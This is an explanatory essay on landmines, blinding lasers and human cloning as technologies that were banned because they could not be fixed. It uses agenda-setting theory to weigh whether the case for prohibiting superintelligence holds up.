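# Banning technologies that cannot be made safe or humane: landmines, blinding lasers, human cloning and the case for prohibiting superintelligence

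## What does it mean to ban a technology because it cannot be fixed?

Governments usually allow dangerous technologies under certain conditions. A car needs brakes and a licensed driver, and a drug needs trials and a prescription. Occasionally, governments have banned a technology outright because they judged that no change in its design would make it acceptable. Anti-personnel landmines, blinding laser weapons and the cloning of human children are three such cases, and most of the rules against them date from the decade after 1995. Some people now want the same treatment for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

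### The three bans

An anti-personnel mine is an explosive that its victim sets off. The treaty banning these mines, as published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines one as a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which excludes mines meant for vehicles. In September 1997, 89 states adopted the treaty at a conference in Oslo, according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. It is usually called the Ottawa Convention because it opened for signature in Ottawa that December. *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page from Cambodia's mine-clearance agency, CMAC, reports that 122 governments signed within the month. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land.

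A blinding laser weapon aims a beam at a person's eyes to destroy their sight. Even a low-power beam can wreck the part of the retina that handles fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On 13 October 1995, states meeting in Vienna added a fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) (Doswald-Beck, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1996). The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols each restrict one kind of weapon. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), or Protocol IV, prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether the victim has bare eyes or wears glasses. It also prohibits transferring these weapons to anyone, but does not mention production.

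Reproductive cloning would create a child nearly genetically identical to a living or dead person. The usual method is to put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, prompt the egg to divide, and place the embryo in a womb. Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had produced a sheep, Dolly, in this way. No binding worldwide treaty followed, so the bans are national. Japan banned reproductive cloning in 2000, the United Kingdom in 2001 and France in 2004, and many other countries have their own rules. British law allows research cloning, which stops at the embryo, under licence.

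### Prohibition, regulation, moratorium, technical fix

A prohibition forbids a whole class of technology or activity, while a regulation sets conditions for it. International law on landmines does both. Protocol II of the CCW restricts how armies may use mines, and the Ottawa Convention bans one type of mine, except for a minimum number kept for training deminers. The Arms Control Association reported that the states that wanted a ban overwhelmingly rejected last-ditch American attempts at Oslo to amend its comprehensive terms. However, the Ottawa preamble also welcomes the 1996 revision of Protocol II and urges states to ratify it.

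A moratorium is a prohibition meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met, though it can be as strict as a permanent ban while it lasts. The UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on exports of anti-personnel mines in December 1993, four years before the permanent ban.

A ban on a device usually doesn't restrict the science behind it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, distinguishes treaties that try to stop an underlying technology from spreading from treaties, such as the Ottawa Convention on landmines, that forbid making and keeping a weapon but leave the technology itself unrestricted. Other agreements cap numbers or govern only what armies do in war. Chemists in countries that joined the Ottawa Convention still make explosives. Soldiers still carry laser rangefinders, because Protocol IV's ban depends on a weapon's purpose and sets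 no limit on beam power. Lamberth and Scharre also give a reason for complete bans that applies whether or not a technology can be fixed. They write that in wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because a simple rule is easier for both sides to follow.

A technical fix is a change to a technology's design that removes the harm people object to while keeping its use. A fence around a minefield may save lives, but it isn't a technical fix because it doesn't change the mine's design. Making a blinding laser too weak to hurt anyone isn't one either, because the laser would then be useless as a blinding weapon. Whether a change counts as a fix also depends on which harm people object to. The preamble to the Ottawa Convention contains at least two objections to mines: they have severe consequences "for years after emplacement",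 and warfare must distinguish civilians from combatants. A mine that reliably blew itself up after a month would largely meet the first objection. It would do little about the second, because during that month a civilian could set it off as easily as a soldier could.

### Three judgments behind one phrase

"It cannot be fixed" meant something different in each case.

Landmines had a proposed fix, the self-destructing mine, which blows itself up after a set time and usually has a battery that runs down to disarm it if that fails. The objection was that these mines would fail too often in the field, which depends on how high a failure rate people living on the land should have to accept. Suppose an army lays 100,000 mines and the self-destruct mechanism works 99 times in 100. A thousand mines stay in the ground. If the backup disarms nine in ten of those, a hundred are still live, and nobody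 walking across the field knows where they are. People could agree that this is an enormous improvement and still disagree about whether it is enough. Better engineering could, at least in principle, settle that argument.

Engineers could not make blinding lasers humane, because causing permanent blindness is the purpose of the weapon. Protocol IV bans these weapons but only regulates lasers that might blind by accident, such as a rangefinder that damages an eye in its path. For such systems, FAS explains, parties must take all feasible precautions. Protecting victims would have been an alternative to a ban, but Doswald-Beck, who worked in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a brochure in which the Committee explained to governments why no protection was possible.

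The obstacle to safe human cloning was ignorance. Most cloned animal embryos died before birth or soon after it, and nobody knew how to get better results with people. Research might remove that obstacle next year or never, so anyone whose only worry is safety has reason to prefer a moratorium, with a review once the science improves, to a permanent ban. Many people also objected to cloning on other grounds, such as the position of a child made as a copy, and those objections would remain even if the procedure were perfectly safe.

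### Why would an unfixable problem get attention at all?

Political scientists use "agenda" to mean the short list of problems that policymakers are giving serious attention to at a given time. The three bans look odd under two well-known accounts of how that list forms.

Wildavsky (2018) distinguished difficulties from problems in *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, a chapter of his 1979 book *Speaking Truth to Power*, which Palgrave later reissued. A difficulty becomes a problem only if somebody can do something about it and the attempt is worth the trouble. He called his own inability to go to Mars a longing, not a problem. A problem in policy analysis "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution", and the solution needs an organisation with some incentive to carry it out.

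John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an explanation of policymaking when there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. He divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, attention moves from one problem to another, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists refine proposals, sometimes for years, until a few are practical and acceptable enough to survive. In the politics stream, public moods shift, governments change, and decision-makers gain or lose the motive to act. Major change requires all three to meet in a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close unused. Because attention moves quickly and proposals take time to develop, advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for a suitable problem.

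Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, conclude from this that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists, a conclusion they call partly counter-intuitive. The framework is still in use. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) cites Kingdon on why only some issues reach government agendas, and says that one result of managing an agenda badly is that policy windows close "before viable solutions have enough evidence".

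Governments gave landmines, blinding lasers and human cloning enough attention to legislate or negotiate treaties about them, even though, on a quick reading, a technology that nobody can fix should be among the last things to reach a crowded agenda, like Wildavsky's trip to Mars.

By "solution", Kingdon and Wildavsky meant something a government can do, which includes banning a device as well as repairing it. Kingdon listed tests that a proposal usually has to pass before a policy community will back it, and a ban can pass them even if the device remains as dangerous as ever. "Technical feasibility", for instance, means that the policy will work if implemented. For a landmine ban, that depends on whether armies can give up the weapon and whether others would notice if they did not, rather than on how reliable a self-destruct timer is. The remaining tests are whether the proposal fits the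 specialists' values, its costs are tolerable, the public will accept it and elected officials are likely to be receptive.

This leaves two ways in which "it cannot be fixed" might help a ban. People might start paying attention when they hear that a danger has no remedy. Or the claim might remove a competing option. As long as a repair looks credible, officials can require it and leave the technology legal, but once they stop believing in it, prohibition is the main answer left. In Kingdon's terms, the first effect would be on the agenda, the subjects that get attention, and the second would be on the alternatives, the options people consider once they are paying attention. The second effect could occur even if the subject had reached the agenda long before for some other reason.

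Kingdon's framework may not fully apply here, because he studied the United States federal government and two of the three bans are international treaties. Later scholars have applied it well beyond the United States, though. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They also worry that the language of streams and windows is so flexible that it is hard to say precisely what caused what. The framework is therefore useful for raising questions about the three bans, but weak as proof.

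### From the three bans to superintelligence

Superintelligence does not exist yet, and the worry about it starts from how developers build today's AI. They train it instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. In training, an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and the developers then have to test the system to find out how it behaves. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend, is the proposed technical fix, because success would remove the danger while keeping the technology usable.

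In a 2000 essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people could not shield themselves from the most dangerous coming technologies, including AI, and that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". Matthijs Maas returns to this idea in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He distinguishes delay from restraint, which he defines as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Halting AI progress until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can align it would be a moratorium in the sense above. Permanent relinquishment would give up more, because aligned AI might bring great scientific and economic gains and help with other global dangers. Maas argues that the less likely safe alignment looks, the stronger the case for relinquishment.

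The three bans enter as evidence that relinquishment can happen. Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. In each of the three cases, the people who pressed for a ban or adopted it judged that no technical fix would make the technology acceptable.
2. That judgment put the technology on the agenda.
3. The resulting bans worked.
4. Superintelligence is unfixable in the same sense.
5. Therefore effort should move from alignment research to prohibition.

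Step 1 is about what people believed when they acted, and engineers at the time may have disputed those beliefs. Step 3 needs a standard for "worked". Lamberth and Scharre treat success in arms control as a matter of degree, because even the agreements they consider most effective, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, have exceptions and violators.

"In the same sense" in step 4 could mean any of three things. Alignment methods might exist but fail too often, as critics said of self-destructing mines. The danger might be inseparable from the capability, as it is with blinding lasers, so that removing it would leave something short of superintelligence. Or the problem might only be that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, as with cloning, in which case a moratorium follows more naturally than a permanent ban. Step 5 also assumes that alignment research and a campaign for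 prohibition compete for the same people, money and political attention.

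## Why were landmines banned when self-destructing mines were on offer?

Of the three bans, the one on anti-personnel mines is the hardest to explain by the lack of a technical fix, because one was available. In May 1996, governments wrote a standard for self-destructing mines into international law. Sixteen months later, states adopted the Ottawa Convention, which bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct.

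### How a mine works

The simplest type, the blast mine, is a small sealed case of explosive with a pressure plate on top. A soldier arms it and buries it just below the surface. When someone steps on the plate, a detonator sets off the main charge, and the person usually loses a foot or a leg. Fragmentation mines often have a tripwire and throw metal over a wider area, so one mine can kill several people.

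Armies lay mines to slow or redirect an attacker. An ordinary mine has no timer or receiver, so the army that laid it can't turn it off when the fighting stops. The explosive can still work after decades in a plastic case. By then, soldiers have lost the minefield maps, front lines have moved, and people who fled have come home to plant crops. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government. Children are more likely than adults to pick up an explosive on purpose, often because they mistake it for a toy.

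### The fix and its numbers

UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the revised mine protocol that CCW members adopted on 3 May that year, sets rules for the metal content, timer and battery of a better mine.

Some mines are almost entirely plastic, and a detector sensitive enough to find them also reacts to nails and cartridge cases in the field. The protocol therefore bans anti-personnel mines that give an ordinary detector a weaker signal than 8 grams of iron would. This makes clearance faster and safer, but it doesn't protect a farmer who has no detector. The United States had wanted the rule to cover all mines, according to a US Senate report on the protocol, but the final text covers only anti-personnel mines.

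The timer makes the mine self-destruct. If that fails, the battery eventually runs flat and the mine can't fire, though it stays in the ground. The protocol calls this backup self-deactivation. It requires at least 90% of armed mines to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

Suppose an army lays 10,000 mines built exactly to those limits. On day 30, 9,000 have blown up and 1,000 are still in the ground. By day 120 at most 10 may still work, so flat batteries must have disarmed 990 of the 1,000. A better timer leaves less for the battery to do, because the limit applies to the share that fails to self-destruct multiplied by the share of those whose backup fails too:

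| Timers that fail | Mines left on day 30, of 10,000 | Share the backup must disarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the limit) | 1,000 | 99% |
| 5% | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 10 | none |

A mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. If 10,000 ordinary mines stay live for 20 years, the total is 73 million mine-days. In the worst case the protocol allows, 10,000 self-destructing mines all stay live for the full 30 days, the 1,000 that fail to self-destruct stay live until day 120, and ten of those last the whole 20 years. That comes to about 460,000 mine-days, a cut of more than 99%, and over four-fifths of them fall in the first four months.

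So on paper the fix deals with nearly all of the harm that comes after a war. The doubts about it lay elsewhere.

One doubt was that, for the first month or so, a self-destructing mine may put civilians in more danger than an ordinary one, because nothing marks where it lies. Under the protocol, an army may lay ordinary mines by hand only inside an area that it marks, fences and watches, and it must clear them before it leaves unless another force takes over the area and accepts the job. Mines that meet the self-destruction standard don't have to be marked or fenced. An army can also drop them from aircraft or fire them from artillery, and it must warn civilians "unless circumstances do not permit".

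Another question was whether mines would perform as designed. The limits set a standard for how manufacturers design and build mines, but no inspector checks that they meet it. The Senate report lists an effective way to verify compliance among the American aims for the talks, but the protocol instead contains annual conferences, national reports, consultations and a duty to punish offenders. States that could not comply at once could also delay applying the self-destruction rules to their existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect.

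The best field evidence came in 2002, when the investigative arm of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office, reported that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. A contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found more than a thousand of them unexploded. The mines in that sector alone amount to a failure rate of around 1%, well below the protocol's 10% limit, and most of them probably could no longer explode. But a deminer who finds one can't tell, and has to treat it as live.

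### Leaving the CCW

Campaigners for a ban organised well before any of these numbers were settled. Human Rights Watch and five other groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose surgeons operated on mine victims, called for a ban in February 1994.

They took their case to the CCW's review conference, which worked by consensus, so any member could block a ban. Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, blames that rule for an outcome she describes as slight technical adjustments. That slightly understates the protocol, which contained most of what the United States had asked for and would have changed how armies use mines. But it was a defeat for anyone who wanted mines banned. The United States, France and Britain preferred to continue in the Conference on Disarmament, another UN body in Geneva where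 one objection can also block a treaty.

Canada took a different route in October 1996, when its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 and sign a ban, although no treaty text had been agreed. Talks followed in Vienna, Brussels and Oslo, and Austria wrote the draft treaty. The ICBL and the Red Cross commented on the draft as it developed, and Kamnerdrat describes them as more or less technical consultants to Canada, Austria and Norway. In Oslo, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote.

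In the CCW, a state that believed in self-destructing mines could insist on them. The Ottawa talks were for governments that had already said they wanted a ban, and a state that disagreed could stay away or be outvoted. The change of venue meant that supporters of self-destructing mines could no longer stop other states from banning them, though they were never persuaded that the mines were an inadequate solution.

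### Were the mines worth having?

Campaigners also disputed the claim that armies needed mines at all. In March 1996, during the CCW talks, the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study it had commissioned from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked on mine clearance for the United Nations. Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. A minefield works as intended only if soldiers lay it carefully, record it, watch it and cover it with fire, and armies under pressure rarely did all of this. The study concluded that the harm mines did to civilians far outweighed their limited military value.

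There are reasons to be careful with this finding. The Red Cross had already called for a ban when it commissioned the study. Few single weapons would decide the outcome of a war, and a mine that delays an attack for an hour may save a platoon without affecting that outcome. Most of the 26 conflicts also involved ordinary mines, so they provide little evidence about modern mines that an army can scatter quickly in front of an advancing enemy, the use that American planners cared about most.

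Still, the study changed the argument. A government has a strong reason to pay for better mines if they are indispensable, but it can give them up if they are merely useful. Kamnerdrat describes other groups making the same case, including the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, and argues that their technical assessments broke governments' monopoly on military evidence.

### What the United States asked for at Oslo

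The American delegation came to Oslo in September 1997 with a list of changes:

- an exception for the mines defending South Korea;
- a narrower definition, so that the treaty would not cover anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines;
- a delay before the treaty took full effect, which in one version let a country put off some of its duties for nine years;
- stronger verification;
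- a right to withdraw in wartime.

Only the change to the definition concerned the technical fix. American "mixed" systems such as the air-dropped Gator scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines, which stop soldiers from walking in to remove the anti-tank mines. Both kinds self-destruct. Under the narrower definition, the United States could have joined the treaty and kept these systems.

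The other delegations refused. The ICBL had been lobbying for a treaty with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes, and there were practical reasons for one. An exception for Korea would have been hard to deny to the many other countries with tense borders. An exception for self-destructing mines would have let the few armies that had them keep them while everyone else gave up their mines. President Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

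### Victims or failure rates?

The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, and the UN called for an export moratorium in December 1993. Governments had therefore been giving the problem serious attention for at least three years before they agreed how many mines could fail to self-destruct. This order suggests that doubts about self-destructing mines did not put landmines on the agenda. If they had, attention should have grown after governments tried such mines and found them inadequate.

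In those early years, the campaigners wrote mostly about victims. *The Coward's War* (1991), by Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, described Cambodian amputees and called for a ban. Kamnerdrat credits such fieldwork with moving the debate from national security to public health, because it showed that civilians made up most of the casualties.

Richard Price, a political scientist, gave the best-known account of the campaign in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He argues that campaigners created the issue by spreading information about the scale of the harm, then built networks that reached into governments. They also "grafted" the new rule onto older ones, such as the taboo on chemical weapons and the duty to spare civilians. They reversed the burden of proof, so governments had to explain why they still needed mines. In his account, the harm to victims came before arguments about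 the weapon's design.

But visible victims can't be the whole explanation. Mines had been maiming civilians since the Second World War. According to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian review of arms control, the 1949 Geneva Conventions dealt only with who should clear the mines, and public outrage in the 1970s led to the original Protocol II of 1980, which regulated mines without banning them. Some of the most famous pictures also came too late to have prompted Canada to launch its process. Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, three months after it began.

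The Cold War had also ended by the 1990s, which Project Ploughshares links to a new interest in the security of people as well as states. New governments took office in Britain and France in the spring of 1997, and both backed the treaty. Kamnerdrat attributes France's switch to public pressure organised by Handicap International, a French charity, but the election is at least as plausible a cause, and their effects are hard to separate.

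The unreliability of self-destructing mines did matter once the issue had attention and governments had to choose between better mines and no mines. Even then, it was only part of the objection. Campaigners called mines inherently indiscriminate, and a perfect timer would not change that while the mine is live. The Ottawa Convention allows a design change that answers this objection. If a soldier watches the ground and fires the charge himself, the same explosive falls outside the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, because no victim sets it off. Governments therefore judged the victim-operated trigger, rather than the explosive, to be beyond repair.

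The evidence suggests that landmines reached the agenda because of their victims, and that doubts about self-destructing mines then helped decide what governments did. Price's account supports this, but it covers one successful campaign, so it can't show how much each tactic contributed. The order of events is better evidence for the same conclusion.

### What the ban achieved

Many more countries have joined the Ottawa Convention than the less strict Amended Protocol II, which permits self-destructing mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 countries bound by the convention in November 2026, while the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 106 parties to the protocol in mid-2025. But the countries with the more important armies, including the United States, Russia, China and India, have joined the protocol and stayed out of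 the convention.

The ban's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all, and 157 of the 162 members report that they have none. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010, and both still hold stocks. Thirty-two members have cleared all the mined land they knew of, most recently Croatia, in March 2026.

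Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports that 1,115 square kilometres of land were cleared in 2024, nearly three times the 2023 total. But ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) attributes 80% of that to non-technical survey, in which teams collect records and interview local people, and often conclude that the land was never mined. The area that deminers physically cleared fell sharply.

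Casualties fell for years and have since risen. The Monitor recorded about 3,300 people killed or injured in 2013, the lowest total since it began counting in 1999. The figures below for the years since 2020 come from The Insider's report *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026, in Russian) and from successive editions of the Monitor.

| Year | People killed or injured |
|---|---|
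| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2021 | about 5,500 |
| 2022 | about 4,700 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Civilians were 84% of the 2025 casualties whose status the researchers could establish, and half of the civilians of known age were children.

These totals are a poor measure of the treaty because they include every kind of explosive left behind by war. ICBL-CMC attribute 1,540 of the 2024 casualties, about a quarter, to factory-made anti-personnel mines, and 2,077 to improvised mines, which armed groups build themselves. The treaty covers both, because it defines mines by how they go off, regardless of who made them. But rebel groups don't sign treaties or hand over their stocks. The figure for factory-made mines is still bad news, because it had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011.

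Half of all casualties in 2025 were in two countries that never joined the mine ban treaty, Myanmar with 1,891 and Syria with 1,602. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the latest increase to newly laid mines, particularly in Myanmar, and to the returns to Syria. Myanmar's toll was lower than the 2,029 that the Monitor had reported for 2024, but Syria's rose by 587, which is most of the worldwide increase of 650. Many of the people hurt in Syria walked into existing minefields, and a working self-destruct timer is supposed to prevent this kind of lingering harm.

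### The members that left

No country had withdrawn from the treaty until 2025. On 18 March that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

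A withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after the country gives formal notice, unless it is at war by then. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The remaining members, meeting in Geneva in December 2025, expressed "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American countries thought too weak.

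The armed forces of some of these countries had advised that they could manage without mines. Latvia's reviewed the question in January 2024 and recommended staying in the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry and that watching a minefield around the clock would take a lot of people, much as Blagden had argued in 1996. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave, and the Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. ICBL-CMC sets out these statements at length, and as a campaign it has reason to. They don't show that the later decisions to withdraw were wrong, since a government can reasonably want an option that its generals don't need yet, but they do make the withdrawals look more like a response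 to fear of Russia than to new evidence about mines. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the ICBL, told reporters that the governments wanted to show their people they were doing something, and asked how mines were supposed to stop drones.

Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, according to The National, and its officials have said it might lay them along the border and export some to allies. Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. All five countries are still parties to amended Protocol II, so any mines they lay must either meet the 1996 standard for self-destruction or be kept inside a guarded fence. If Poland laid its whole order outside fences and the mines barely met the standard, almost 15,000 would still be live after 120 days.

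The treaty doesn't let a country at war leave, so Ukraine announced on 18 July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it fought Russia, which has used mines extensively on Ukrainian land since 2022. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move in December. Human Rights Watch regards Ukraine as still fully bound. Since then Ukraine has continued to acquire, make and use anti-personnel mines, including some dropped by drones and some made with 3D printers.

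Ukraine's position shows a problem with the treaty's design. Its drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when the temptation to lay mines is strongest, so they barred countries already at war from withdrawing. This gives a government that thinks it may soon have to fight a reason to withdraw first, as five governments have done.

### American policy since 1997

The United States still treats self-destructing mines as an adequate fix, and its presidents have disagreed mainly about where to use them. George W. Bush decided in 2004 to give up "persistent" mines, which lack a self-destruct or self-deactivation feature, and keep the others. Barack Obama restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Donald Trump's first administration dropped that limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in June 2022, and Trump's second administration has removed it again.

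The 2020 statement has the clearest version of the American argument. Vic Mercado, then the Pentagon's acting head of strategy, wrote that mines were a vital tool against a larger enemy in the early stages of a war, and that withholding them would risk American lives. He argued that self-destructing mines would not threaten civilians after a conflict because they blow up or go dead within a set time. The policy continued to forbid persistent mines, and Mercado pointed out that it protected civilians more than amended Protocol II requires.

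The mine-day arithmetic supports much of this argument. Nearly all of the people now losing limbs to old mines are victims of weapons that American policy also forbids. But Mercado's assurance covers civilians only after a conflict, and in a long war the danger from self-destructing mines is to those living through it. American practice also casts doubt on the claim of vital need. Abramson reports that, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, the United States did not use anti-personnel mines in the decades after the treaty.

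The United States has since loosened its limits twice. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, as an exception to its own policy and apparently in breach of the 1992 export moratorium. Officials told reporters the mines were non-persistent. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo rescinding the 2022 policy. The memo ended the geographic restriction and let regional commanders decide where and when to use non-persistent mines, with a fuller policy to follow. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) describes the memo as part of a wider dismantling of rules meant to limit harm to civilians.

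American forces may already have used mines again, in March 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the Landmine Monitor on photographs and video, located by independent researchers, which indicate that US aircraft may have scattered Gator mines in or near populated parts of Iran. The Monitor's editors identify these as anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention doesn't cover, and treat American use as possible but not established. Gator is one of the mixed systems that the American delegation tried to keep out of the treaty at Oslo.

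## Why were blinding lasers banned before they were widely deployed?

Blinding lasers had few known victims when governments banned them, whereas the Ottawa Convention followed half a century of landmine victims. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) named eight countries with reported research programmes, but the organisation believed that none had begun full-scale production or issued the weapons in significant numbers.

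There were claims that lasers had been used as weapons before the ban. Britain put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s, and FAS lists a claim that Iraqi lasers injured over 4,000 Iranian soldiers during the Iran-Iraq War. American military medical intelligence thought that some laser injuries had probably occurred in that war, possibly because soldiers aimed tank rangefinders at the enemy. But campaigners had no victims to show the public comparable to Cambodia's landmine amputees. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls Protocol IV the first ban in more than a century on a weapon that armies had not yet widely deployed, and it has served as a model for one proposed agreement on superintelligence.

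### What a laser does to an eye

Visible and near-infrared light, with wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres, passes through the front of the eye, and the lens focuses it on a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Focusing makes a laser beam at least 100,000 times more intense, so a beam too weak to mark the skin can still destroy the retina. The beam may burn the tissue directly, and a very short pulse can also create a shock wave that bursts blood vessels, spilling blood under the retina or into the clear jelly in front of it. Even a burn at the edge of the retina, which would normally do little harm to sight, can bleed into the centre.

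In one accident that Human Rights Watch describes, a 19-year-old German was watching an American tank on manoeuvres at dusk, from about 25 metres away, when he saw a bright red flash and immediately lost some of the sight in both eyes. His doctors concluded that no medical treatment worked for such injuries. *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of questions and answers that the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote for sceptics, gives one exception. Surgery may help if the beam has damaged only the outer retina, but the surgeon has to operate within about 48 hours in a completely sterile theatre, which a wounded soldier is unlikely to find near a battlefield.

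Protection looked no more promising, because laser goggles block only particular wavelengths. They work well when the wearer knows the laser's wavelength in advance. Most military rangefinders use 1,064 nanometres, and the British army gave goggles to its armoured crews in the 1991 Gulf War. A filter could even block the whole near infrared, which people can't see anyway. But weapons can use visible light too. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) lists American designs that worked at 500–600 nanometres, at 670 and at 808–980. A single weapon can also fire several wavelengths at once or switch between them in less than a second. Goggles that blocked every colour an enemy might use would leave the wearer unable to see.

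A shutter triggered by a laser beam would have to close within picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, to protect the eye. In 1988 the US Air Force could only advise its people to take cover, shield their eyes with their hands and "close one eye".

Peters quotes an American Army legal memorandum, also from 1988, which argued that protective gear and defensive action could keep injuries down. The Marine Corps was less confident, and warned that enemies who could change a laser's frequency might make it impossible for marines to use binoculars or even look towards the enemy.

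The closest thing to a technical fix was a laser that only dazzled, overwhelming a soldier's sight for a few minutes without injury. But a beam spreads and weakens as it travels, so a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. The Chinese manufacturer Norinco advertised both effects for its ZM-87, which could injure eyes at two to three kilometres and dazzle at ten. To be sure of only dazzling a target, a soldier would need to know the distance, the haze in the air and whether the target was looking through binoculars. In daylight, when the eye is less sensitive, the light needed to dazzle is close to the amount that causes permanent damage. The ICRC considered deliberate dazzling virtually impossible in battle, while Human Rights Watch reported that experts disagreed about whether a reliably temporary weapon could ever exist.

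### From science fiction to Vienna

According to Arkin, Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Government experts discussed the idea at two conferences in the mid-1970s, and some doubted that anyone would build such weapons soon. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck recalls that a few interested states objected and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference issued only a general appeal for care in developing new weapons. Sweden then raised the matter at the UN in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

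The ICRC decided to find out whether the threat was real. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts:

- The first, in June 1989, asked whether manufacture was likely and whether the weapons would actually blind people.
- The second, in mid-1990, studied the lasers, the injuries and the possible means of protection.
- The third, in November 1990, compared blindness with other war wounds.
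- The last, in April 1991, brought in 37 officials from 22 countries to discuss the law.

The third meeting addressed governments' argument that it was better to be blinded than killed. Army lawyers made a serious case for this, pointing out that American troops would use lasers only at ranges where they could lawfully shoot the same soldier dead. Opponents replied that most people who are shot survive. According to the ICRC, 60% of war casualties survive and fully recover, whereas nobody recovers from a destroyed retina. The ICRC also expected armies to use lasers alongside guns, and a blinded soldier is an easy target. The American argument works only if lasers replace bullets, which no army was proposing.

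The officials at the last meeting disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but the vast majority favoured a treaty. Landmines led to a forum for negotiating one. In 1993, public outcry over mines prompted France and other members to ask for a conference to review the CCW. Doswald-Beck describes "persistent and intensive pressure" from Sweden to widen the conference's terms. The final terms did not mention lasers, but they referred obliquely to the convention's "existing or future Protocols", which allowed supporters of a laser ban to raise it at the conference.

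Support grew quickly once talks began. In August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke on the subject favoured a ban. The next month the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The ICRC also recruited medical associations, groups of blind people and veterans. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. The CCW required consensus, so US opposition alone was enough to block a protocol.

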